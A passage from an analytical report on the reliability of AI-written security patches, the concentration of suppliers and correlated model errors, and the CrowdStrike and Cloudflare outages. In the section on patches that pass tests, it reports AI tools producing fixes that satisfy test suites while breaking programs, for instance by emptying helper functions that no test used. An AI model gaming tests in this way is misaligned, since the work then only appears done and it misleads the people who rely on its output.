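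Results are better on simpler flaws. Snyk, which sells tools for fixing code, tested models on about 150 flaws without showing them the tests. Models working alone produced a secure and working fix 72% to 75% of the time. This figure is unlikely to be inflated, because Snyk benefits when models alone fall short. It is nearly three times the clean rate in the Off-by-1 Labs study, and the simpler flaws seem to explain most of the difference.

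Vendors also report how many changes from their own fixing programmes maintainers accept. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says that by 22 June the programme had sent 64 proposed changes to open-source projects and that maintainers had accepted 37. Many of the other 27 were still awaiting a decision rather than rejected, and some of the changes added tests or security scanning instead of repairing a flaw. Acceptance shows that someone who knows the code thought the change was worth having, but it doesn't show how the change behaved six months later.

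Anthropic told 1Password that writing patches has outpaced checking them. It recommended checking patches by running the patched program where possible, instead of only reading the code, and keeping experts in the software as the final reviewers for now.

### Patches that pass the tests and break the program

Many organisations fix flaws in libraries, which are packages of code that someone else maintains, by updating to a repaired version instead of editing the code themselves. An AI tool can make the update, but the new version may also behave differently in ways the rest of the program was not written to handle. Such changes, called regressions, are more likely to cause outages than an incomplete fix is.

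A benchmark called SCA RemBench tested three AI coding tools on security patches in 25 open-source projects. *1 in 5 AI-Generated Security Patches That Pass Tests Still Break Production*, an unsigned article about the benchmark, gives plausible examples of faulty patches. One patch, for a program built on the web server toolkit Express.js, replaced several helper functions with empty ones. The tests passed because none of them used the helpers, but the program stopped reading the parameters in web addresses correctly, and users would have received wrong results with no error message. Another patch, for the networking library quic-go, compared errors against a value from the wrong package, so the code could no longer recognise certain network failures.

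The headline figure deserves less trust than the examples. The benchmark scores each tool out of 100, with half the weight on compatibility, 30% on correctness and 20% on precision. A score of about 82 does not mean that roughly one patch in five adds a defect, as the article claims, because a tool could get that score by making small mistakes in every patch or by ruining a few. The article also doesn't describe anyone installing the patches in a live system. It does support the claim that the tools' scores rose by 7.4 points, to 89.5, when they had to plan first by listing what had changed between versions and which parts of the program depended on it.

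Luo, He and colleagues at Monash University and Microsoft studied the same danger more systematically in DepBench, published in August. *Update from Hell* (2026), an article on their work, describes upgrades that pass a project's automatic checks but silently change the size of a number type or the way the program reports errors. Either change could break a program that exchanges payment totals with another.

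In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) examined whether AI-written changes add security flaws when fixing bugs unrelated to security. They looked at changes written for more than 20,000 bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source projects. In the November 2026 version, they confirmed by hand 135 new flaws in the changes written by Meta's Llama 3.3, against 12 in the developers' own changes for the same reports. On a smaller set of reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano added 3 flaws and the developers 2. The gap had almost closed, but these counts are too small to show that it is gone. Agent tools also added flaws, including 44 from OpenHands, all in its changes for 11 reports. New flaws were more common where a patch altered more code than usual or the report lacked specific information.

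Llama 3.3 introduced 135 security flaws, fewer than one for every 100 reports. This adds little to a bank's security risk, but the figures do not include changes that broke something without creating a security flaw.

### How often people get it wrong

The AI rates can't show an added risk without a human rate for comparison. The Off-by-1 Labs study had no human group, and the nearest substitute is an accidental comparison with fixes that maintainers wrote. The Linux maintainers' first repair of Copy Fail contained the same off-by-one error that the models reproduced, and the maintainers corrected it one change later. The maintainers of the web server freenginx turned down a Trail of Bits patch and wrote their own, which let a client crash the server. flyingpenguin scores this as no clean human fixes out of two. That is a fair jibe, but two fixes are far too few to establish a rate.

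An older and much larger study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017), examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 flaws in 682 open-source projects. It found that 7% of security fixes did not fully close the hole and nearly 5% harmed the software in some way. Both rates are probably underestimates, because a bad fix usually comes to light only when someone notices and corrects it.

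Recent work suggests how many failed fixes go unnoticed. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in JavaScript packages, reran published attacks against the versions that official advisories listed as repaired. In 94 cases the attack still worked. Some of these were clerical mistakes, such as an advisory naming the wrong version. But in two packages the attack worked even on the newest release, so updating didn't protect users. Those releases were being downloaded more than 980,000 and 500,000 times a week.

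Fixes by people fail in much the same ways as fixes by models. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of flaws that needed more than one patch, describes a repair in which an added check on device names created a new flaw. In another case, the complete fix came 18 days after the incomplete one, long enough for an attacker watching the public code to notice. Models sometimes do better than the official repair. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), researchers tested models on flaws that let users do things without permission. Some models that fixed a 2023 flaw in the data system InLong also protected a second route that the maintainers had missed for more than three years. The researchers still judged the models limited at this kind of repair overall.

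People also disagree about what counts as a good fix. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them, but they also accepted only 68% of the human reference changes, which real projects had adopted. An AI acceptance rate of 50% looks much better compared with 68% than with 100%.

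The table separates the two kinds of bad fix for the three sources that allow it. For Team Atlanta, the table covers only patches that passed the automatic checks, shown as a share of all 630 attempts.

| Source and fixes counted | Left a hole open or added one | Broke or changed the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password: 6,080 AI drafts, six hard flaws | 53.9% | 20.1% |
| Team Atlanta: 630 AI drafts, 63 planted flaws | at most 15% | 9% |
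| Li and Paxson: over 4,000 released fixes by people | 7% | nearly 5% |

The AI and human rows are not directly comparable. The AI figures describe drafts that nobody had reviewed, while the human figures describe fixes that had already gone through whatever review the project had. Human programmers' first drafts are surely worse than 5% and 7% suggest, and a maintainer would reject many of the AI drafts. Settling the matter would require tracking released AI-written fixes and released human fixes for similar flaws over some months. Without that comparison, the evidence supports only the claim that unreviewed AI patches break software about twice as often as released human ones on ordinary flaws and about four times as often on hard ones.

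Releasing more fixes can do more harm even if their quality stays the same. Suppose every fix Microsoft released were as likely to do harm as those Li and Paxson studied. A typical month before June 2026, with about 100 fixes, would have included 5 harmful ones, and October, with 1,415, would have included about 70. Microsoft tests its fixes more than a small open-source project can, so the real numbers are probably lower, but they would still rise fourteenfold.

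## How reliance on a few suppliers links failures together

A fourteenfold rise in harmful fixes would be easier to cope with if the failures affected different organisations at different times. Whether they do depends largely on how many organisations share a supplier.

If 100 banks each have a 1% chance per year of an outage caused by a bad fix, an average of one bank per year has an outage, however the banks buy their software. If every bank has its own supplier and the suppliers have nothing in common, no bank has an outage in about 37% of years, exactly one does in another 37%, and ten or more do in roughly one year in 13 million. If all 100 use the same supplier and a bad fix breaks every customer, all 100 have an outage in one year out of 100 on average, and none do in the other years.

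A single bank has no reason to prefer either arrangement, because its own risk is 1% in both. Its customers have reason to prefer separate failures, because one day with every bank down does more harm than 100 separate days with one bank down.

Statisticians describe this difference with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For the number of banks that fail in a year, it is

variance = n·p(1−p)·[1+(n−1)ρ]

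Here n is the number of banks, p is each bank's chance of failing, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two banks, which the formula assumes is the same for every pair. It is 0 when one bank's failure gives no information about the other's, and 1 when the two always fail together. The part before the bracket is the variance when failures are uncorrelated. The bracket grows with n−1 because each bank's failure can be correlated with those of the n−1 others. For the 100 banks, the variance is 0.99 when ρ is 0 and 99 when ρ is 1.

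A correlation too small to notice between any two banks can still matter across a whole industry. If the correlation ρ between any two banks' failures is 0.01, one bank's failure raises another's chance of failing from 1% to 2%. The variance in the number of failures among 100 banks is then nearly double what it would be if they failed independently, and among 1,000 banks it is eleven times as large.

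The table gives four arrangements, assuming that a bad fix breaks all of a supplier's customers and that suppliers fail independently.

| Suppliers for the 100 banks | Average failures a year | Variance | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, with one bank each | 1 | 0.99 | 1 in 13 million | practically zero |
| 10, with ten banks each | 1 | 9.9 | 9.6% | practically zero |
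| 2, with 50 banks each | 1 | 49.5 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1, with all 100 banks | 1 | 99 | 1% | 1% |

Splitting the banks among ten suppliers makes a ten-bank failure more frequent than with one supplier, but nearly eliminates the chance of losing every bank. The variance alone does not determine the worst case. Suppose the 100 banks have separate suppliers, but all the suppliers' products contain the same library, which takes down every bank about once in 1,100 years. If each bank's total risk is still 1%, the variance is 9.9, the same as with ten suppliers, but all 100 banks can fail together.

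Even when banks share one supplier, ρ can be below 1, because a bad fix may break only some of them. The faulty length check in the file-transfer server hurt only banks with long file names. If a supplier sends out a bad fix one year in 50, and each bad fix breaks a random half of its customers, each bank's annual risk is still 1%, but ρ is about 0.5.

### Code, pipeline and urgency

Organisations can fail together because they run the same code, receive changes through the same vendor's pipeline, or are all rushing at the same time.

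Shared code is often hidden. Two rival vendors may build on the same open-source library, so a bank that buys from both for safety still depends on that library. In November 2026 researchers found a serious flaw in the programming language Java. About 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies use Java, according to a New York Times figure quoted by Hendrix and Faler. Few of those companies could have avoided it by choosing their vendors more carefully.

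A vendor builds, tests and sends out updates through its pipeline. A weakness in the pipeline can affect customers who run different products, because the same test system and release rules may cover all of them. The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 was a failure of this kind.

Urgency can cause organisations to fail at the same time even if they share neither code nor vendors. A frightening disclosure, or a deadline such as CISA's three days, leads many teams to cut their testing short in the same week, and each then makes its own mistake. In one week of November 2026, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration all had outages. Hendrix and Faler took this as a sign that the rush to patch was breaking things. The timing is suggestive, but large organisations have outages fairly often, and reporters look harder for them when outages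 are already in the news.

AI-assisted searching may make patching urgent for more users at once, because separate teams can find the same flaw at about the same time. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, an October 2026 account of a campaign to repair the web programming language PHP, reports that the security firm Calif found a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol and that another firm, Wiz, found it independently. A hostile team might do the same. On the oss-sec mailing list, where open-source developers discuss security, Jeremy Stanley wrote in April that he was tempted to treat every flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and so to give up on embargoes, the agreements to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. A later contributor had seen little evidence of duplicates, having reported about a dozen flaws to one large project without anyone calling them repeats. Without embargoes,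 every user of a product would start patching on the day of the report, before vendors had finished testing a fix.

Using several suppliers protects a bank, or an industry, against one vendor's faulty pipeline, but it protects against shared code only if the suppliers' products are built on different code. It doesn't reduce the urgency of patching and may increase it, since the same staff then have more vendors' patches to test in the same week.

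### The dispute over software monoculture

Security specialists have argued for more than twenty years about whether everyone should run the same software. The best-known case for variety is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which compared the dominance of Microsoft Windows with a farm that grows a single crop. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities.

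The central argument of Geer and colleagues' 2003 paper was that a spare machine protects against random faults, such as a failed disk, but gives little protection when it has the same weakness as the original. Guarding against a shared weakness requires a different kind of machine. The paper was about attacks, but the reasoning also applies to bad fixes. A bank that updates its main and standby data centres at the same moment will lose both to a bad fix. Geer and colleagues also argued that once software passes a certain level of complexity, repairing one flaw tends to create others, and that Microsoft's software had passed it. The trade association that published the paper had long warned against Microsoft's dominance, though it stated that the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

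A few years later the US Air Force decided to run virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers, and asked two Cornell computer scientists, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, to convene experts on the risk. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported that uniformity helps against some attacks and hurts against others. Many attackers get in through badly chosen settings, and one configuration locked down by experts will have fewer such mistakes than thousands of machines set up separately by their administrators. Uniformity hurts when the attacker exploits a programming error, because the same attack then works on every machine. Variety is also risky when the machines on a network trust each other, because an attacker can break into the weakest kind and move from there to the rest.

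Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that uniform software combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Automated diversity means randomly changing low-level details of each copy of a program, such as where it keeps its data in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack built for one copy then usually crashes other copies instead of taking them over. The method is of little use against a bad fix. For example, a length check that refuses 70-character names will refuse them in every copy, wherever the program keeps its data. The experts at the workshop also had no data on how common attacks through bad settings were, so they had to assume that such attacks dominated.

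Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, later accepted much of the criticism. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) still calls monoculture dangerous but finds three faults in the original analysis. First, computers that run the same software differ in their firewalls, settings and patch levels, and the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety is expensive, and one system run by experts is safer than two run by people who know each only a little. Third, two systems are barely more diverse than one, and they give an attacker a second way in.

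The last point is weaker for bad fixes than for attacks. In the table, moving from one supplier to two cuts the chance of losing every bank from 1% to 0.01%, because a bad fix from one supplier does not spread to the other's customers. This gain depends on each bank relying on only one of the two. If every bank needs both, such as one for payments and the other for logins, each bank's yearly risk rises to nearly 2%.

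Companies keep choosing uniform systems to save money. Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* points out that a single system is cheaper to maintain and to train staff on, and that its parts are easier to connect. The company that chooses one keeps those savings, while other companies and the public bear much of the damage from a joint failure.

Defenders of large vendors can also reply that these vendors are better at the job because they have more testers, more experts and more to lose. Suppose the single supplier is half as likely to fail as the small ones, so that each bank's annual risk falls to 0.5%. Every bank benefits, and the average across all 100 drops to one failure every two years, but all 100 still fail together about once in 200 years. The large vendor would have to be more than 100,000 times as reliable as the small ones to make a failure of ten or more banks as rare as it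 is with 100 unconnected suppliers.

That comparison favors the small suppliers too much because it assumes they are unconnected. If they all build on one library that breaks every bank once in 200 years, their worst case is as frequent as the large vendor's and their average is higher. The argument for variety therefore depends on how much the alternatives share, which can now include AI.

### Different models, similar mistakes

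If a hundred vendors share no code but all use the same AI model to write their fixes, the same mistake could appear in all hundred products. Using different models would help only if those models make different mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

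Newer work finds similar correlations in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 among the errors of 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates, or about 0.65 when a few questions with extreme answers are given less weight. Contrary to Kim and colleagues, it found that models of the same family were not noticeably more alike than models of different families. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

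Experiments with code bear more directly on patching than legal questions and forecasts do. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The new experiment used five AI coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed an entry test. Each then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected if the failures had been independent. A common cause was a geometry mistake in which many programs used the circle through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

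Changing the tool often did not help. Among pairs of programs from different tools in which both had failures, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, because it removes mistakes that only one program makes, but not mistakes that two share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. About two thirds of the pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance, and 72% did so on inputs at the edge of what a problem allows. A file name of exactly the maximum length would be one example. Voting among five solutions gave 44% of the improvement that independent solutions would have given, and only 24% when all five came from one model.

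Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, while Kim and colleagues found that better models made more similar errors. The two groups used different measures. Kim's group counted identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, while Nogueira's counted cases where models failed the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed. None of Nogueira's twelve models was among the strongest of late 2026, so neither result shows whether the models that now write fixes are becoming more alike.

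Security mistakes recur too. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models received identical requests for small automation programs, and only three of the vulnerabilities in the results were unique to one model. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model also repeats some flaws of its own across unrelated kinds of applications. A vendor that changes models would get rid of some recurring flaws and keep others.

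All this weakens the use of AI to check AI. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and the graders overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Dividing the number of opinions, n, by the bracket in the variance formula, 1+(n−1)ρ, gives the number of independent opinions they are worth. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) applies this to an automatic checker that marked eight answers by one small model to the same question. The checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight results were worth 1.7 independent ones. A vendor that asks one model to review a fix eight times may likewise get the equivalent of fewer than two independent reviews.

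Similar mistakes do not have to cause failures on the same day, however. If a hundred vendors release fixes with the same misjudged limit, the fixes will arrive on different dates and encounter different file names, so the outages would be spread over months. For the failures to coincide, something has to trigger them together, such as a date on which every copy of the faulty code misbehaves, or an attacker who learns the models' common mistake and tries it on product after product. Correlated errors between models are therefore probably a greater danger for security than for outages, where a shared update channel delivers the same mistake to many customers at once. Nobody has yet tested this on released fixes.

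### Few suppliers of models, fixing tools and clearinghouses

The supply of AI patching is concentrated. *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, by Sonatype, a company that tracks open-source components, lists four AI flaw-finding programmes that had already led to published vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic, OpenAI and two smaller companies, AISLE and XBOW, run one each. The list predates July 2026 and omits Google, whose CodeMender also writes fixes. Microsoft controls Windows as well as GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and GitHub's Autofix tool, which repairs code there.

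Several of these companies also belong to the new clearinghouses, which collect reports of AI-found flaws, remove duplicates and coordinate repairs. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, whose founding members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Citi and JPMorganChase. Akrites has one security response team and one confidential disclosure process. It sends fixes to each project's maintainers, and if an important package has no maintainer, it acts as "maintainer of last resort".

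Chainguard, another founder of Akrites, leads a second coalition of two dozen companies called Athena. By late June, Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 open-source projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Athena plans to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before anyone discloses the flaws.

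The US government started its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. The White House (2026) says that it already collects and prioritises flaws from many industries, and that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the Pentagon) take part. Under the executive order that created it, the clearinghouse also coordinates the distribution of patches, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. In Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts thought the government's promises overblown but saw some use in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

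A clearinghouse can make joint failures less likely. According to the Linux Foundation, before Akrites, organisations worked separately on the same flaw and sometimes released conflicting patches. A single well-tested fix is better than several hurried ones, and preparing before a flaw is disclosed shortens the rush to patch afterwards. For PHP, OpenAI's coalition spent two months helping to prepare protections before the flaws became public.

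The same arrangement also gives thousands of organisations one fix, one priority list and often one release date. If the fix is faulty, everyone who installs it has the same fault, and confidentiality means that fewer outsiders have had a chance to notice it. Varun Badhwar of Endor Labs, a founding member of Akrites, welcomed it because "one trusted fix reaches everyone who depends on the code", but a faulty fix would reach them too. The Linux Foundation and the White House announced their clearinghouses without explaining how they would test a fix at scale or whether they would stagger its release. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, wants Akrites to measure success by how many patches organisations deploy, which rewards speed. Counting the fixes that customers had to withdraw would be a useful second measure.

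## Updates sent everywhere at once: CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have both caused large outages by sending a faulty update everywhere at once. In July 2024, CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a small file meant to collect information about attacks. In December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, disrupted more than a quarter of that traffic while protecting its customers from a newly published flaw. Neither company attributed its outage to AI, but Cloudflare's is still the closest precedent for a rushed fix to an AI-found flaw because it began with an emergency defence. Both companies published technical accounts that trace the mistakes from start to finish.

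### CrowdStrike: a form with one field too many

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each customer's machines to watch for signs of attack. The company updates the sensor's code by releasing new versions. Between releases, it sends small data files, called channel files, that list patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for. It can add a new attack method to the list within hours, without changing the program.

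The sensor's code contains something like blank forms, and a channel file contains filled-in copies of them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a form that the company added in February 2024 to catch attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs pass data to each other. The form's definition listed 21 fields, but the code that was supposed to supply a value for each field supplied only 20.

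The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months. The sensor had no need to look up a value for a field that held a wildcard, which matches anything. The 21st field held a wildcard in all 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases and in the four filled-in forms that the company sent to customers in March and April.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more, and one of them had a real pattern in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checks these files before release. It compared the new file with the form's definition, which allowed 21 fields, and passed it. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to fetch the 21st value from a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed. Checking the list's length would have prevented this, much as a similar check would have closed the hole in the banks' file-transfer server.

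The crash took down the whole computer rather than a single program because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart as a normal application can. Security companies accept this danger because from the kernel their products can see activity across the whole system, start before most malware does, and resist attackers who try to switch them off. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup, so many of the affected computers crashed, restarted and crashed again.

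Microsoft tests and certifies each new version of the sensor with the channel files that are current at the time. Files that CrowdStrike sends later never go through that process, so customers' machines were the first to run the certified sensor with the file that crashed it.

### Why every customer received it together

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of its sensor code went first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also keep some or all of their machines one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to channel files. The company relied on the March stress test, the validator and the four earlier successes, and released the new file to all customers at 04:09 UTC.

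CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, after 78 minutes. Any Windows machine that was online in that time and running version 7.11 or later, which dated from February, could receive it. Customers that stayed a version behind as a precaution therefore still got the bad file, unless their sensors were older than 7.11. The release began just after midnight in New York, so office computers that had been shut down for the night escaped, while servers running all night did not.

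The staged release of the sensor in February could not have caught the mismatch in its code, because no data file yet used the 21st field. Staging the July data file, which triggered the fault, would almost certainly have caught it. After loading the file, the sensor crashed the next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, so a canary group of ordinary Windows machines would probably have started failing within minutes.

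Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated the next day that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The estimate covers more machines than Microsoft's crash reports, which come only from a sample of customers who agree to send them. The percentage is a poor measure of the damage, because CrowdStrike's customers are mostly organisations, many of them running services that other people depend on. ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* lists grounded flights, television channels off the air, and disruption at banks, hospitals and shops. A supplier's share of the computers in one industry matters more here than its share of all computers.

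### Repairing the machines by hand

Withdrawing the file stopped new machines from receiving it but did not fix most of those that had already crashed, because a computer stuck in a restart loop cannot reliably download a correction. Microsoft said some customers recovered by restarting their machines several times, presumably because the sensor sometimes fetched the good file before it read the bad one.

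For the rest, someone had to follow the steps on Microsoft's support page *KB5042421*. They turned the machine off and on, went through several menus to start Windows in safe mode (a reduced mode that loads few extra programs), opened a command window, deleted the file whose name began with "C-00000291" and restarted. If the organisation had encrypted the disk, the user might also need a 48-digit recovery key, which they had to look up on another device. Microsoft soon released a USB tool that automated part of the work, but someone still had to plug it in.

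By the afternoon of 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. CrowdStrike notes that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The 99% covers all of its Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so it can't show what share of the 8.5 million machines had recovered.

The repair time is easier to estimate than the total loss. If each of the 8.5 million machines took a technician 15 minutes, the repairs would need about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years of full-time work. The 15 minutes is an assumption, too high for machines that recovered by restarting and too low for a display screen on an airport ceiling or a laptop whose owner had to read out a recovery key over the telephone. A total in money would also have to include the sales that businesses lost while their systems were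 down and the losses of people who had never dealt with CrowdStrike, such as stranded passengers. That total would depend heavily on whose losses the estimate included.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike made the narrow repairs quickly. By 25 July it had added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and by 27 July its build tools rejected any form whose definition and code didn't match. It planned to send the first repair to existing sensors by 9 August and to correct the validator by 19 August. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

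The broader changes matter more because the next mistake will be a different one. CrowdStrike now tests every filled-in form, whereas it previously ran the full stress test only when it introduced a new type of form. It releases each new file in stages, pausing after each group to look for crashes, slow machines or a surge in false alarms. Customers can also decide when and where new files arrive. A hospital could hold them back from its operating theatres for a day, but the machines there would lack the newest detections during that time.

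Other security companies could make the same kind of mistake, and Microsoft met with them about the problem that September. According to *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), Microsoft explained its own method of gradual release and discussed what the companies could share. Microsoft now works with antivirus makers in its partner programme to define and follow safe deployment practices.

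Outsiders cannot easily judge how well CrowdStrike's reforms work. Its root cause analysis appeared 18 days after the outage, too early to report any experience with them. Convincing evidence would be a later faulty file that crashed a canary group and went no further. A vendor has little reason to publicise such an event, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system is catching bad files or has not yet received any. Customers could ask CrowdStrike for a record of the files it has stopped and how many machines each one reached.

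### Cloudflare: an emergency defence

When someone visits a website that uses Cloudflare, the request goes first to Cloudflare's servers, which block what looks like an attack and pass on the rest. Cloudflare runs those servers itself, so its customers can't postpone an update.

On 3 December 2025 the developers of React, a widely used open-source toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw in how some servers running React handle incoming data. The flaw, known as React2Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10. It let an attacker take control of a server with a single request and no password. Attacks began within hours, and *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026) reports that working attack code was public within 30 hours of the patch.

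Security partners had warned Cloudflare in advance, and it switched on rules to block the attack at 17:00 GMT on 2 December, the day before the disclosure (Cloudflare, 2025). It still urged customers to update React, and told paying customers to make sure they had its "managed" set of firewall rules turned on.

The rules could check only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's contents, because the firewall copied only that much into memory. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, a page by the security vendor Miggo, describes attackers padding their requests with junk so that the dangerous part lay past the part that firewalls read. Cloudflare therefore decided to raise its limit to one megabyte, the default maximum in Next.js, a popular framework built on React.

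According to an account Cloudflare (2025) published the same day, it began gradually rolling out the larger limit on 5 December. During the rollout, its engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the new size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. To do this they used a separate system for global settings, which sends changes to every server within seconds.

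Cloudflare turned off the tool with a "killswitch", a standard way of disabling a misbehaving rule. It had used the killswitch many times, but never on this type of rule, which runs another set of rules and collects the results. The servers correctly skipped the rule and then looked for its results, which did not exist. On Cloudflare's older server software, this caused an error, and visitors saw an error page instead of the website. The bug had been in the code for years. The newer version, written in the programming language Rust, did not have it.

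Cloudflare's engineers made the change at 08:47 UTC, and it had reached the company's whole network by 08:48. Automatic alarms led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. According to TechInformed, the services that reported trouble included the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai.

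The outage affected only customers who were still on the older software and had the managed rules turned on. Paying customers who had followed Cloudflare's advice two days earlier were therefore more exposed than those who had ignored it.

Cloudflare staged the change its engineers thought might be risky, but sent the one they thought harmless to every server at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software newsletter, called the second change "seemingly innocent". People rushing out an urgent fix make quick judgments like this about every small preparatory step, and can easily get one wrong. A rule that only risky changes need staging would not have prevented this outage.

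### The outage two weeks earlier

Cloudflare had failed in a similar way on 18 November, for longer and with no emergency to explain it. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, chief executive Matthew Prince (2025) calls it the company's worst outage since 2019.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or an automated program (a bot). Every five minutes, a database query produced a file listing the features, or request traits, that the model considers, and Cloudflare sent the file to all its servers. At 11:05 that day, engineers changed the database's permissions to control access more precisely, and as a side effect the query began to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it could handle up to 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software stopped with an error instead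 of continuing with the old file.

Errors reached customers at 11:28. Cloudflare was updating the database one part at a time, normally a safeguard, but this made things worse. Whether each new file was good or bad depended on which part of the database had answered the query, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers first suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' computers, also went down by coincidence. They restored an old copy of the file at 14:30 and had everything working by 17:06. Cloudflare later said the main failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, compared with three hours in Prince's timeline.

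Comparing the two outages suggests why the December repair took minutes and the November one took hours. In December engineers had just made a change by hand, so they had an obvious cause to check when the alarms went off. In November they had changed a database permission, but the file that broke the servers came from an automatic process that nobody had touched. They made the database change in stages, but each new file still went to every server at once.

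Cloudflare's own systems also depended on the network that had failed. Its login page used a Cloudflare service that tells people from bots, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings to route around the failure. After the December outage, the company said its security controls had kept staff from reaching the tools they needed to fix the problem.

### The repair programme

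After its November outage, Cloudflare told customers that it would stop single updates from causing failures across its network. It had not finished this work when the second outage came 17 days later, in December, and it believed the work would have helped. It then froze changes to its network and, on 19 December, published *Code Orange* (2025), a plan to release settings as carefully as code, with health checks at every stage and automatic rollback. Cloudflare conceded in the plan that sending changes almost instantly was useful but "rarely necessary".

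The programme itself caused an outage. Some customers own blocks of internet addresses and have Cloudflare announce them to the rest of the internet. Staff removed these blocks by hand when customers asked, and the programme aimed to replace risky manual steps like this with automatic ones. The new automatic task was meant to request a list of the blocks awaiting deletion, but because of an error in its request, it received a list of all the blocks and began deleting them (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

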